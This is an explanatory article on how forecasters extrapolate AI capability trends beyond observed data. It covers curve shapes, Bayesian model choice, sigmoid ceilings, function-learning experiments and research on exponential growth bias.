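# How forecasters extrapolate AI capability trends beyond the range of observed data

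## Extending a curve beyond its data

Extrapolation means estimating a quantity outside the range in which anyone has measured it. Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on it. Researchers plot the performance of successive AI systems against time or the computing power used to build each one, then extend the curve past the last point. Forecasters also extrapolate populations, energy costs and epidemics.

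Extrapolation estimates values beyond the measured range, so data constrain the estimate on only one side, rather than on both sides as in interpolation. Its reliability depends on whether the curve keeps its shape beyond that range, and a curve of AI capability may be speeding up, levelling off or about to turn.

### Shapes of curve, and the logarithmic axis

Five curve shapes recur in technology forecasts. In the formulas below, t is time, y is the quantity being forecast, and the other letters are positive numbers that a forecaster adjusts until the curve fits the data.

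| Shape | Formula | Plain meaning | On a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | Adds the same amount b in every unit of time | Rises, but ever less steeply |
| Exponential | y = a × 2^(t/d) | Doubles in every period of length d, the doubling time | Straight line |
| Superexponential | y = a × 2^(t/d + ct²) | Doubles in ever shorter periods | Bends upwards |
| Sigmoid (S-shaped) | y = L/(1 + b × 2^(−t/d)) | Grows almost exponentially, then levels off at a ceiling L | Starts almost straight, then bends over and goes flat |
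| Nonmonotonic | for example y = a + bt − ct² | Changes direction, here from rising to falling at t = b/2c | Changes direction at the same moment |

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios rather than the equal amounts of an ordinary axis, so the step from 1 to 10 takes as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period, so it appears as a straight line. A reader can see at a glance whether the growth rate has stayed constant and can extend the line with a ruler. But large differences look small on this axis. On a chart that runs from 1 to 1,000, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two misses by only a tenth of the chart's height. The axis also cannot show zero or negative values.

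Some superexponential curves eventually grow even faster than the formula in the table. If the first doubling takes a year and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into ten years, and the curve has no value after that date. No physical quantity can follow such a curve to its end, so anyone who uses one must also decide where it stops applying.

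The sigmoid needs a closer look, because its early part resembles an exponential so closely. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write the growth of the logistic curve, the most common sigmoid and the one in the table, as

y′ = k(1 − y/L)y

where y′ is the growth per unit of time and k the initial growth rate. While y is small compared with the ceiling L, the bracket is close to 1 and the growth is practically exponential. As y approaches L the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. The inflection point, at which the curve stops speeding up and begins to slow, comes at half the ceiling. On a logarithmic axis the slope of the curve is k(1 − y/L), which falls from the very beginning, although at first by amounts too small to notice. At the inflection point it has dropped to half its initial value.

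### Four points and their continuations

Suppose someone measures a quantity at t = 0, 1, 2 and 3 and finds 1, 2, 4 and 8. The obvious formula is 2^t, which matches every point exactly. The cubic polynomial (t³ + 5t + 6)/6 does too. At t = 3, for instance, it gives (27 + 15 + 6)/6 = 8. The sigmoid 1000/(1 + 999 × 2^(−t)), which has a ceiling of 1,000, matches every point to within 1 percent, with its largest error at t = 3.

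| Curve | t = 1.5 | t = 3 | t = 4 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 2^t | 2.83 | 8 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Cubic, (t³ + 5t + 6)/6 | 2.81 | 8 | 15 | 176 |
| Sigmoid, 1000/(1 + 999 × 2^(−t)) | 2.82 | 7.94 | 15.8 | about 506 |

Interpolation is safe here because the curves agree to within 1 percent at t = 1.5. They are still close one step beyond the data. At t = 10 the exponential is almost six times as high as the cubic, and at t = 20 it exceeds a million, while the cubic is at 1,351 and the sigmoid is at 999.

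All three formulas describe real processes. Bacteria that divide once an hour multiply as 2^t. The cubic gives the largest number of pieces that t straight cuts can make of a cake. The sigmoid roughly describes a rumour spreading through a town of 1,000 people, which slows as the tellers run out of people who have not heard it. Someone who knew which process had produced the numbers could easily predict the value at t = 10, but no one could identify the process from the numbers alone.

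Other curves are also candidates. The superexponential 2^(t + t²/200) stays within about 3 percent of every point and reaches 1,448 at t = 10. It is just as easy to build a curve that turns downward. Subtracting (5/8) × t(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) from the cubic changes nothing at the four measured points, where the product is zero, but brings the curve down to zero at t = 4. More generally, *FACT* (2022), a paper on finding the rules behind number sequences, notes that whatever continuation one proposes, some polynomial will fit it.

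### Why a good fit does not settle the matter

In-sample fit is how closely a curve matches the data used to fit it, and out-of-sample accuracy is how closely it matches data not used to fit it. In *Sampling Distributions of Post-Sample Forecasting Errors*, Makridakis and Winkler (1989) observed that statistical theory had concentrated on fitting errors, although people who use forecasts care about the errors that come afterwards. They compared the two kinds of error and showed that they differ widely.

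Another defect of in-sample fit is that anyone can improve it by adding parameters (adjustable numbers) to the formula. Lafarguette and Raboun (2023) warn in their course slides, *Model Evaluation*, that with enough parameters the fit is always perfect. Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, illustrates this with ten measurements of a falling ball. A ninth-order polynomial passes through all ten, while the law of free fall misses them slightly, but few people would prefer the polynomial for predicting the eleventh. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) add that when a researcher tries several models, one of them will quite probably beat a simpler benchmark in-sample even if the benchmark is true. Out of sample, the simpler model has the advantage unless the larger one really is better.

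Forecasters can therefore test a curve by holding back the latest data. When fitted to only the points 1, 2 and 4, the exponential predicts 8 for t = 3 and the parabola, (t² + t + 2)/2, predicts 7. The measured value is 8, which counts against the parabola. But the sigmoid with its ceiling at 1,000 also passes, predicting 7.94, because the held-back point lies far below the ceiling. The test checks a curve only as far as the held-back data, and a forecast usually has to extend further.

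### What the prior contributes

When several curves fit about equally well, the forecaster's choice among them must rest on something other than fit. Statisticians call it the prior: what the forecaster believes about the shape of the curve before seeing the data. Bayes' theorem gives its exact role:

odds between two curves after the data = odds before the data × (probability of the data under one curve ÷ probability of the data under the other)

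If the measurements have an error of a few percent, the ratio in brackets is close to 1 for the exponential, the cubic and the sigmoid above. Observing 1, 2, 4 and 8 therefore barely changes the odds among these curves.

One way to choose among curves that fit the same data is to prefer simpler ones, and people do seem to reason this way. *The Human Kernel* (2015), a study of how people extrapolate, gives the example of the sequence 9, 15, 21, which most people would continue with 27 rather than 149.5. In *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, the physicist David MacKay (2003) shows that probability theory can justify this preference. He considers the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. The rule "add 4" continues it with 15 and 19. A certain cubic rule, which computes each number from the one before, reproduces the same four numbers but continues with −19.9 and 1043.8. MacKay gives the two families of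 rules equal odds at the start, lets every parameter range over a stated set of values, such as whole numbers from −50 to 50, and calculates how probable the observed sequence is under each family. The sequence is about forty million times more probable under the additive family, because the cubic family spreads its probability over far more sequences.

This calculation rewards simplicity without any initial bias towards it, but it still depends on the stated ranges. MacKay acknowledges that "there is no such thing as inference or prediction without assumptions." He expects the details of the ranges to matter less as data accumulate, but Fowlie shows how much they can matter when data are few. He compares a quadratic and a cubic law for a falling object on four measurements, and finds the quadratic favoured by a factor of about 120 when the extra cubic term may be large. If the forecaster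 has reason to think the term must be tiny, the factor falls to about 1 and the preference for the simpler law disappears. The sensible range depends on the case, with large values suiting a fluttering sheet of paper and tiny ones suiting a possible drift in the force of gravity. Fowlie also cites the biologist Francis Crick's warning that simplicity is useful in physics but can be a dangerous guide in biology. *FACT* gives a small example of how the right continuation depends on the subject. Most people continue 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 with 8, by adding the last two numbers, but a chemist counting the possible alkanes (a family of hydrocarbons) needs 9.

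A forecaster can combine several curves instead of picking one. MacKay points out that an ideal Bayesian forecast averages over all the candidates, each weighted by its probability. Equal weights on the exponential, the cubic and the sigmoid would give about 569 at t = 10. That figure is no more objective than the curves and weights behind it, since other weights could put it anywhere between 176 and 1,024, but averaging does require the forecaster to state the weights.

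The difficulty is worst for curves that will level off or turn. Early data on a sigmoid reveal much more about its growth rate than about its ceiling. In the worked example, raising the ceiling from 1,000 to 1,000,000 changes the value at t = 3 by less than 1 percent, but raises the value at t = 20 from 999 to about 512,000. Sandberg and colleagues prove a stronger result by constructing a family of curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling. Below that level, even infinitely many error-free measurements could not distinguish one ceiling from another. A forecaster can still fit a logistic curve to such data and obtain a precise ceiling, but the precision comes from the choice of the logistic formula.

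Sandberg and colleagues find that such fits tend to place the inflection point near the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. Their main historical case is oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Later forecasters repeatedly announced an imminent peak, but production kept rising. They had plenty of data and a sound reason to expect an eventual peak, but could not date it. Epidemic forecasts face a similar problem. *Parametrization Model Motivated from Physical Processes for Studying the Spread of COVID-19* (2020) fitted a three-parameter curve to daily case counts in Greece and other countries. It concluded that accurate prediction was impossible using only data from before the turning point, but that predictions were good with data from near or just after it.

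Sandberg and colleagues recommend, above all, knowing the process behind the curve. In a simulation, they drew five noisy points from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they left the growth rate unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. This supports their advice less than it appears to, because they had assumed beforehand that every ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely. A procedure that made no use of the data would therefore have averaged exactly 1.

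### Choices that every forecaster makes

Anyone extrapolating a trend chooses, knowingly or not, which quantity to measure, which stretch of data to use, and what shape of curve to fit.

The quantity being forecast can limit the shape of its curve in advance. A percentage score on a test cannot pass 100, so its curve has to level off even if the underlying ability does not. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and human researchers checked, gives the example of MMLU, a broad exam for language models. Scores on it rose from about 44 percent in 2020 to over 86 percent by 2024, so they cannot double again. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, and it has no built-in limit.

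The choice of which period to extrapolate from matters most when the growth rate has changed. If a quantity doubled once a year for four years and then every six months for two, its average doubling time over the six years is nine months. Two forecasters can both read this data correctly and assume exponential growth, yet one who uses the full record will expect 16-fold growth over the next three years, while one who uses only the last two years will expect 64-fold.

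*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) documents its choice of quantity, data and curve for one projection of AI capabilities to the end of 2030. It projects the time horizon at 80 percent probability, relative to GPT-4's. The data run from February 2019 to November 2025 and include only the models with "gpt" in their names, 10 of the 32 available. The curve is exponential, fitted as a straight line through the logarithms of the values. Each choice is defensible, but a different one would have changed the projection for 2030. According to Sarma and colleagues, all trend extrapolation also assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau that changes the course of the curve.

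Forecasters also differ in how they extend a curve. Some use unaided judgement, looking at past data or recalling it and then estimating a value. Others fit a formula and use it to calculate the value. Many combine the two, for example by computing a trend and then adjusting it, or by putting judged quantities into a formula. The cases below cover all three approaches. Laboratory volunteers continue a curve by eye, scaling laws are fitted formulas, and experts on panels can consult any trend they like before they answer.

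## Learning experiments: the pull towards straight lines, and curves that turn

Psychologists study people's prior assumptions about curves with function-learning experiments. Participants learn from examples how one continuous quantity depends on another, then predict values outside the range of those examples. They usually see neither a formula nor a chart, so their predictions reveal what shape they assume the curve takes beyond the examples.

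### The task and its main result

DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, ran a classic version of the task. They told 108 students that they would learn how the dose of an unknown substance affects arousal. On each trial, a horizontal bar showed a dose between 0 and 100. The student predicted the arousal by setting the length of a second bar, on a scale from 0 to 250, and a third bar then showed the correct value. The 200 training trials came in random order and used only doses between 30 and 70. After a short break, the students completed 45 test trials without feedback: 15 with new doses inside the trained range, 15 with lower doses and 15 with higher ones.

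Each student learned one of three functions. The linear one was y = 2.2x + 30. The quadratic one, y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12, rises to a peak at a dose of 50 and then falls. DeLosh and colleagues called the third exponential because its formula contains an exponential term. Unlike exponential growth, which speeds up, this function rises more and more slowly towards a ceiling of 200.

By the end of training, the average error was 2.4 units on the scale of 250. For new doses inside the trained range it was 3.2 units, with no reliable difference between the functions. Outside the range, the students' estimates continued in the right general direction, well beyond any value they had learned. But on both sides they systematically overestimated the exponential and quadratic functions and underestimated the linear one.

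The overestimates on the quadratic function seem to have come from students extending the curve in a nearly straight line. The parabola stays between 177 and 210 over the trained doses and falls to about 2 at either end of the scale. A straight line that leaves the parabola at the edge of the trained range, with the parabola's slope at that point, reaches about 77 at the end of the scale. Leaving out seven students who did not extrapolate on both sides, the average predictions at the two extremes were 63 and 81, much closer to the straight line than to the parabola. Some individual students, however, followed the parabola almost exactly.

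A straight line extended from a downward-bending curve always runs above it, which explains why the students overestimated both curved functions. If the curve bends upwards, the line runs below it, and people do underestimate exponential growth. The students' underestimates of the linear function are harder to explain, because anyone who had learned the rule "add 2.2 per unit of dose" would have made no systematic error.

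The pattern held when the procedure changed. The number of distinct doses used in training (8, 20 or 50) made no reliable difference. In a second experiment, DeLosh and colleagues changed the subject to a plant hormone and plant height, and told 24 students to learn individual pairs of numbers without mentioning that any relationship connected them. These students overestimated the quadratic function by about as much as the earlier group.

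### Curves that change direction

People find nonmonotonic functions harder to learn than steadily rising or falling ones, even inside the trained range. *A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) lists people's errors in a series of earlier experiments. In one, by the psychologist Eunhee Byun, the average error was 0.18 for a linear function, 0.28 for a quadratic and 0.68 for a cyclic function.

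Byun (1995), in *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, varied how closely a function agreed with what participants already believed about the subject. Participants tended to rely on those beliefs when extrapolating, even after learning the training function very well. Most experiments use abstract bars or invented substances, about which participants have few prior beliefs, so these experiments may understate how much subject knowledge, right or wrong, affects a real forecast.

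In a 2007 experiment, which Lucas and colleagues describe, Michael Kalish and his colleagues arranged learners in chains to reveal their prior expectations. The first learner studied a set of examples and made predictions, which became the examples for the next learner, and so on. Each learner's expectations altered the data slightly, so the influence of the original examples faded and the shared expectations remained. Some chains started with a U-shaped function and others with a falling line or random points, but they all tended to end in a rising straight line through zero with a slope of one. Falling lines lasted longer than U-shapes, which suggests that people find a steady decline more plausible than a change of direction.

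It is less clear what people have learned when they do master a curve that turns. Kalish (2009), in *Nonmonotonic function learning as similarity construction*, points out that competing theories can predict similar responses while assuming different mental representations. He argues that exactly how people extend such curves can help decide between the theories.

People can extrapolate curves that turn, not only straight lines, as Bott and Heit showed in *Nonmonotonic extrapolation in function learning* (2004). According to the review in Said and Fischer (2021), *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning*, Bott and Heit's participants learned periodic functions, which rise and fall in a repeating pattern, and extended them with surprising accuracy compared with other studies. Bott and Heit suggested that participants in those studies may have failed to learn the rule. The repeating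 pattern may have helped, because a person who has noticed the cycle has already seen the shape that comes next. It may also have helped that Bott and Heit tested extrapolation several times during the experiment, whereas other studies train people once and test them once at the end. A comparison between studies cannot show which of these features mattered.

### Competing accounts, with one example

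Suppose a learner has seen the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 with the outputs 9, 16, 21 and 24, and must predict the output for 8. The four points lie on the parabola 10x − x², which peaks at x = 5 and falls to 16 at x = 8.

Rule-learning theories hold that people infer a formula from examples and apply it to new inputs. A learner who has found the parabola answers 16. At the other extreme, a learner who only remembers examples gives the output for the nearest remembered input. That input is 4, so this learner answers 24.

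DeLosh and colleagues proposed a compromise, the extrapolation-association model (EXAM). A learner first finds the remembered input closest to the new one, then recalls the outputs of neighbouring inputs and extends a straight line through them. Here the last two examples, 21 and 24, give a slope of 3, so the answer is 24 + 3 × 4 = 36. The learner works out this line only when asked about a new input, rather than storing it during training.

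Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke's 2004 model, the population of linear experts, assumes that people do store lines, each tied to a region of inputs. In the example, a learner might use the line 7x + 2 for inputs near 1 and 2 and the line 3x + 12 for inputs near 3 and 4. An input of 8 is closer to the second region, so the answer is again 36. The two models make different predictions when the data suggest several relationships at once. In one experiment, Kalish and colleagues trained people on two parallel line segments with a gap between them. Many participants answered inside the gap as if one segment or the other continued through it. The 2004 model can produce this split, while EXAM gives a single typical answer for each input.

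Lucas and colleagues use a Bayesian approach to ask what an ideal learner would predict from a given prior. They do not claim that people carry out the calculation. Their prior gives rising lines a weight of 8, falling lines 1, quadratic curves 0.1 and other smooth curves 0.01, so before seeing any data the learner considers a rising line 80 times as probable as a quadratic curve.

A simplified calculation shows what follows for the example. The best-fitting line, 5x + 5, misses each of the four outputs by 1, while the parabola misses none. If the learner remembers outputs with a typical error s, and the errors follow a normal distribution, then

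probability of the data under the parabola ÷ probability under the line = e^(sum of squared misses ÷ 2s²) = e^(4 ÷ 2s²)

With s = 1 the ratio is about 7, far too little to overcome odds of 80 to 1. The line keeps about 92 percent of the probability, and the weighted average of the two predictions for x = 8, which are 45 and 16, is about 43. With s = 0.5 the ratio is about 3,000 and the average drops to 17. The same person, with the same prior, could therefore look like a straight-line extrapolator or a rule learner, depending on how precisely he or she remembers the points. (The calculation ignores the other families of curves and uses only the best-fitting member of each family it compares.)

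| Account | What the learner relies on | Prediction for x = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule learning | A formula | 16 |
| Memory for examples alone | The most similar example | 24 |
| EXAM | A line through neighbouring examples | 36 |
| Linear experts | A stored line for that region | 36 |
| Bayesian, imprecise memory | Mostly the prior for lines | about 43 |
| Bayesian, precise memory | Mostly the data | about 17 |

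DeLosh and colleagues fitted several models to the last part of the students' training and then compared their predictions with the test results. A model that learned polynomial rules continued the linear and quadratic functions perfectly, so it could not reproduce the students' errors. A model based on similarity to remembered examples hardly extrapolated. EXAM came closest. It produced the puzzling shortfall on the linear function because examples at the edge of the training range have neighbours on only one side, so the model learns them less well, which distorts the slope there. But it produced this shortfall only when its learning settings were fitted separately to each function. With common settings, it continued the linear function as a straight line.

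The average results separate the theories less clearly than this ranking suggests. Lucas and colleagues compared their own models with the same data and found that one containing only straight lines still correlated at 0.97 or more with people's predictions for the linear and exponential functions. The models differed clearly only on the quadratic function, where EXAM reached a correlation of 0.96 and the basic Bayesian model with all four families reached 0.51. The Bayesian model caught up after Lucas and colleagues extended it to let different points belong to different relationships. They acknowledge that EXAM does not account for the nonlinear extrapolation that Bott and Heit observed, and that their own model would need more families of curves to cover such patterns.

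There is also evidence for rule learning. *Structure learning and the Occam's razor principle* reports an experiment in which polynomial formulas of the correct order or higher best explained people's responses in the test regions, although the comparison did not directly include EXAM. Lucas and colleagues argue that the old opposition between rules and similarity is partly a matter of description, because every prior over formulas is mathematically equivalent to some measure of similarity between inputs that yields the same predictions, and vice versa.

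### People who find a rule and people who remember examples

Part of the disagreement between theories may reflect differences between people. Of the 36 students who learned the quadratic function in the first experiment by DeLosh and colleagues, 29 extrapolated on both sides of the trained range. Five extrapolated only for low doses, and two gave flat responses everywhere outside the range, repeating values they had learned. These students' training and interpolation results had not set them apart from the others.

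These differences seem to persist across tasks. *Function estimation*, a study of hand-drawn curves, cites evidence that people who extrapolate smoothly also tend to use rules when categorizing objects, while the others tend to rely on remembered examples. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* supports this and finds that the difference is independent of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it.

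The experiment in that paper used a V-shaped function. Participants trained on inputs from 80 to 120, where the output fell until 100 and then rose, and were tested on inputs from 50 to 75 and from 125 to 150. They counted as rule learners if their predictions stayed close enough to the extended arms of the V. Some people, however, continue the V as a zigzag that keeps alternating between rising and falling. The zigzag fits the training examples as well as the V does, so these people have also found a rule. To account for them, the researchers also measured how far each participant's predictions lay from a zigzag.

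Said and Fischer question the classification more broadly, arguing that people can understand a curve and still extend it badly. They asked 511 people recruited online to predict the size of three bacteria cultures that shrank at an accelerating pace. Participants guessed eight values in chronological order, learning the correct number after each guess, and then predicted the next five without feedback. In the steepest decline, the population fell from 1,036 at the last point with feedback to 34 at the final point. A straight line through the last two points with feedback would end at about 560.

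Fewer than one in five predictions were accurate enough to count as rule-based. Participants also had to identify the process they had just learned from pictures of straight, accelerating and bell-shaped curves, and more than half of their choices had the correct shape. The share was 65 percent among people with rule-based predictions, 61 percent among those who had extended a straight line, and 46 percent among those with flat predictions.

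Guessing explains some of these correct answers, since one choice in three would be right by chance. If everyone who did not know the shape had picked at random, 46 percent correct would mean that about 19 percent knew it, and 61 percent correct would mean that about 42 percent did. Said and Fischer therefore ran a second experiment in which one group drew the curve on a grid, where a lucky guess is no more likely than in the number task. They conclude that guessing does not explain the gap between understanding and prediction. People may struggle to calculate values from a shape they understand, or may choose a straight line because it is easier. An inaccurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster misunderstood the trend.

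### When all the data stay in view

Most of these experiments required people to remember the examples, whereas a forecaster can look at a chart. León Villagrá, Preda and Lucas (2018), in *Data Availability and Function Extrapolation*, tested how much this matters. They gave 322 people, recruited online, 40 training examples each, in ascending order, from a linear, quadratic or periodic function. Participants had to correct each answer until it was nearly right, and then made 40 predictions beyond the examples. One group worked with bars, as in the older experiments. A second group clicked on a scatter plot, where each point disappeared after they entered it. The third used the same plot, but the points stayed on the screen.

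The average error, on an axis running from 0 to 1, was 0.10 when the points stayed visible and 0.19 both with bars and with disappearing points. Plotting the data made no measurable difference by itself, but keeping the points in view roughly halved the error. With the points hidden, people who had learned the linear function tended to drift from its true slope towards the steeper line y = x, where Kalish's chains had also converged. León Villagrá and colleagues conclude that people bring similar expectations to both kinds of task, and that those expectations have more influence when people must rely on memory.

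The comparison mostly supports this conclusion. Visible data reduced errors by about the same amount for all three functions, so the benefit was not specific to curves. The researchers also built a Bayesian model in which people with hidden data remembered only the last five points. It predicted their responses to the linear function well, but for the periodic function it predicted rising lines, whereas many participants drew curves that went up and down. They seem to have remembered that the function oscillated even if they had forgotten the exact positions of its points. When the data were visible, participants also extrapolated the quadratic function better than the model predicted. The model continued it almost in a straight line, while participants drew a steeper curve.

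Seeing earlier values in a list does not seem to help people as much as seeing their shape in a chart. In their second experiment, Said and Fischer showed one group all earlier values as pairs of numbers on a single screen. That group's average relative error for the first process was 1.54, compared with 1.53 for people who saw one value at a time, and only 17 to 19 percent of people in either group made rule-based predictions. The two studies used different functions and procedures, so comparing them suggests a benefit from the graph but does not isolate its effect.

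The older experiments therefore probably exaggerate the pull towards straight lines for forecasters who work from a chart. These forecasters should be better than DeLosh's students at recognising curvature in the data. The experiments used ordinary scales or plain numbers, so they did not test how the choice of axis affects predictions. Someone who extends a visible trend with a ruler predicts equal yearly gains on an ordinary axis and exponential growth on a logarithmic one. It remains open whether people tend to extend the plotted line straight or to expect the quantity itself to grow linearly.

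The evidence on turning curves is harder to apply to AI forecasting. Participants had already seen the parabola, the V and the periodic curve change direction in the training examples, so they were continuing or repeating a familiar turn. These experiments do not show whether people can anticipate a first turn. Scores on some AI tests fall and later recover as models grow, but a forecaster who has seen only the decline can observe, at most, that it is slowing. Any expectation of a recovery has to come from knowledge of the systems themselves.

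## Exponential growth experiments: how far people fall short

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows exponentially. One likely cause is that people tend to expect straight lines, but the function-learning experiments mostly tested curves that flatten or turn. In experiments on exponential growth, researchers give people a quantity that multiplies by a constant factor each period and ask for its value several periods later. People usually answer too low, and the size of the error depends heavily on how the researchers present the problem.

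### The first experiments and their formula

The best-known study is Wagenaar and Sagaria's *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975). They showed people five successive values, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to extrapolate by intuition. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), Timmers and Wagenaar assign the five values to the years 1971 to 1975 and give 22,026 as the best prediction for 1980.

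Wagenaar and Sagaria summarized people's answers in a formula. If a quantity really multiplies by e^b in each period (e is about 2.718), people extrapolate as if it multiplied by

α × e^(βb)

The number β is the share of the exponent that a person takes into account, and α is a general adjustment that does not depend on the growth rate. Someone without bias has α = β = 1. For most participants, β was about 0.20 with numbers and 0.04 with graphs.

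In the example, b is 1, so the quantity grows by 172 percent a year. A person with β = 0.20 and α = 1 would behave as if it grew by 22 percent a year and would predict about 400 for 1980, less than 2 percent of the correct value. With β = 0.04, the prediction would be about 180. A larger α raises the prediction, and according to Timmers and Wagenaar, good extrapolators differed from poor ones only in having a larger α. They picked larger numbers in general but were no more sensitive to the growth rate.

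Forty-five years later, a critique called the study wrong from the start and blamed its design, not the participants' reasoning, for the result. The design is open to doubt. A fourth-order polynomial also passes through all five numbers and reaches 4,353 in 1980, so a participant who gave that answer would have made no logical mistake. Asking for an intuitive answer also ruled out the calculation that most people would do before a real forecast. Rounding matters less, because someone who divided 148 by 55 and kept multiplying by the result would still reach about 20,900.

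These doubts make the study a less reliable measure of the bias's size. They cast less doubt on whether the bias exists, because an answer of 400 is also far below the value the polynomial gives. People still underestimate growth in later experiments that give them the growth rule, which leaves only one correct answer.

In 1977 G. V. Jones proposed that the bias arises because people fit the simplest polynomial that matches the numbers they see. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* points out that this idea can be tested by showing people the same rise from 3 to 148 with three, five or seven numbers. The simplest polynomial gives about 950 for 1980 when fitted to three numbers, about 4,350 with five and about 7,500 with seven. If people extrapolated this way, their forecasts would be closer to the true value when they saw more numbers, but the paper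 reports that more data did not improve them.

### Falling series

Timmers and Wagenaar looked for a way to present exponential growth that the average person could understand. Growth in one quantity often means decline in another, as when a growing population leaves less land per person. They therefore showed 35 students at Utrecht series that fell exponentially from 1971 to 1975. The students had 30 seconds for each of 21 problems and were told to rely on intuition. One group predicted the value for 1980, and the other predicted when the series would reach a stated level.

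With falling series, the students underestimated the change much less than people do with rising ones. The median β was between 0.54 and 0.65, depending on the size of the starting number, and α stayed close to 1. For a series that starts near 25,000 and falls to 683 by 1975, the correct value for 1980 is about 8. The fitted formula puts the median answer at about 24, which is off by a factor of three. For a rising series with the same rate of change, β = 0.20 and α = 1 would give an answer that is off by a factor of 37.

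The students differed widely around this average. The best quarter predicted the falling series about as accurately as is mathematically possible. In the worst quarter, β was still close to 0.20, so reversing the series had not made these students more sensitive to the rate of change.

Timmers and Wagenaar think the rising series were too hard to separate good extrapolators from bad ones. They compare the task to asking people to lift 1,000 kilograms, which would not show who is stronger. The correct answer for a rising series is far above every number people are shown. The numbers shown for a falling series already include most of its decline, and the series cannot fall below zero.

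The results for falling series are also evidence against the idea that people simply continue in a straight line. If the last step in such a series ran from 1,097 to 403, another step of the same size would take it below zero, so straight-line extrapolation would exaggerate the decline. The students underestimated the decline. Timmers and Wagenaar suggest instead that people judge the growth rate from the differences between successive numbers and come closer to the true rate when those differences are large.

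The group that predicted a date did better still. The correct answer was always 1980, and three quarters of these students typically answered 1982 or earlier. Part of this advantage comes from measuring the error in years. When a quantity changes by a factor of 2.5 every year, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three is off by only a little over a year. Timmers and Wagenaar did not ask this question about rising series. If the advantage carries over to them, forecasts of when a trend will reach some level should look more accurate than forecasts of the level itself, even when both come from the same judgement.

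The benefit was smaller with graphs. In a second experiment, 27 students each judged 72 charts, each showing a rising and a falling curve, and decided which curve would reach the edge of the chart first. The two curves always arrived together, but in 67 percent of their judgements the students chose the curve that was slowing down over the one that was speeding up. The preference was strong for sharply bent curves and absent for nearly straight ones. Timmers and Wagenaar concede that straight-line extrapolation would explain this result.

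### Noisy charts and the choice of axis

Technology forecasters usually see a scatter of points, not an exact series. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene tested this situation by asking 521 participants to extrapolate from scatterplots. They varied the function behind the points, the amount of noise and the type of axis, and participants answered either by pointing to a position on the chart or by typing a number.

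Participants extended linear trends precisely and with almost no bias. When the points were noisy, they consistently underestimated exponential growth whichever way they gave their answers, so the error does not come only from a reluctance to type large numbers. It shrank when the curve had no noise, when the chart had a logarithmic axis, and among participants who knew more mathematics.

The researchers explain the error with a model of an ideal observer who has one defect. This observer fits the correct curve to the data as well as anyone could, but occasionally takes a noisy exponential for a quadratic curve, which also bends upwards but grows far more slowly in the long run. A small example shows how easily this can happen. The parabola 0.75t² + 0.05t + 1.05 comes close to the doubling series 1, 2, 4, 8:

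| | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 6 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 2^t | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 |
| Parabola | 1.05 | 1.85 | 4.15 | 7.95 | 28 | 77 |

If each measurement can be wrong by 10 percent, nobody can use the first four points to tell the two curves apart. A person who chooses the parabola has seen that growth is speeding up but will still be wrong by a factor of 13 at t = 10.

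This account differs from Wagenaar and Sagaria's, in which people systematically perceive the growth rate as lower than it is. It fits the three conditions that reduced the error. The curves are easier to distinguish without noise, an exponential is straight on a logarithmic axis while a parabola flattens, and someone who knows mathematics has more reason to consider an exponential. An occasional mistake about the type of curve is easier to correct than a general insensitivity to growth, because a forecaster can test which type fits better once the data cover a wide enough range.

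People's smaller error on a logarithmic chart suggests that they tend to extend the line they see, which helps to answer a question that the function-learning experiments left open. If they expected the quantity itself to grow by equal amounts, they would bend their forecast downwards on a logarithmic chart and underestimate as badly as on a linear one. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* also proposes that a logarithmic axis lets people use their ability to continue straight lines.

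Logarithmic axes also cause errors. In the experiment reported in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people underestimated future growth on an ordinary axis but overestimated it on a logarithmic one. They also read the small marks between the labelled values as if they were evenly spaced in value. A point halfway between 100 and 1,000 on a logarithmic axis stands for 316, but someone who reads the axis as an ordinary one will take it for 550. This mistake always makes the reading too high, which may account for some of the overestimation. The ordinary axis worked better for describing data already on the chart, and people answered around 90 percent of those questions correctly. But about 40 percent chose the wrong answer when they had to compare curves and predict their growth on that axis.

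### Growth rates and doubling times

The wording of a problem can matter as much as the chart. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) asked 227 students in Switzerland to estimate, without a calculator, how many cases of an infectious disease there would be after 30 days, starting from 974. One group learned the daily growth rate and the other learned the doubling time. The students, none of whom studied mathematics, science or engineering, took part in late March 2020, when exponential growth was often in the news because of COVID-19.

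The questions described practically the same growth in the two wordings, but the answers differed greatly:

| Question | Correct answer | Median, growth rate | Median, doubling time | Share too low, growth rate | Share too low, doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow growth (9% a day, or doubling every 8 days) | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 65% | 41% |
| Fast growth (26% a day, or doubling every 3 days) | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 | 90% | 67% |
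| Cases avoided by slowing the growth from fast to slow | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 | 94% | 87% |

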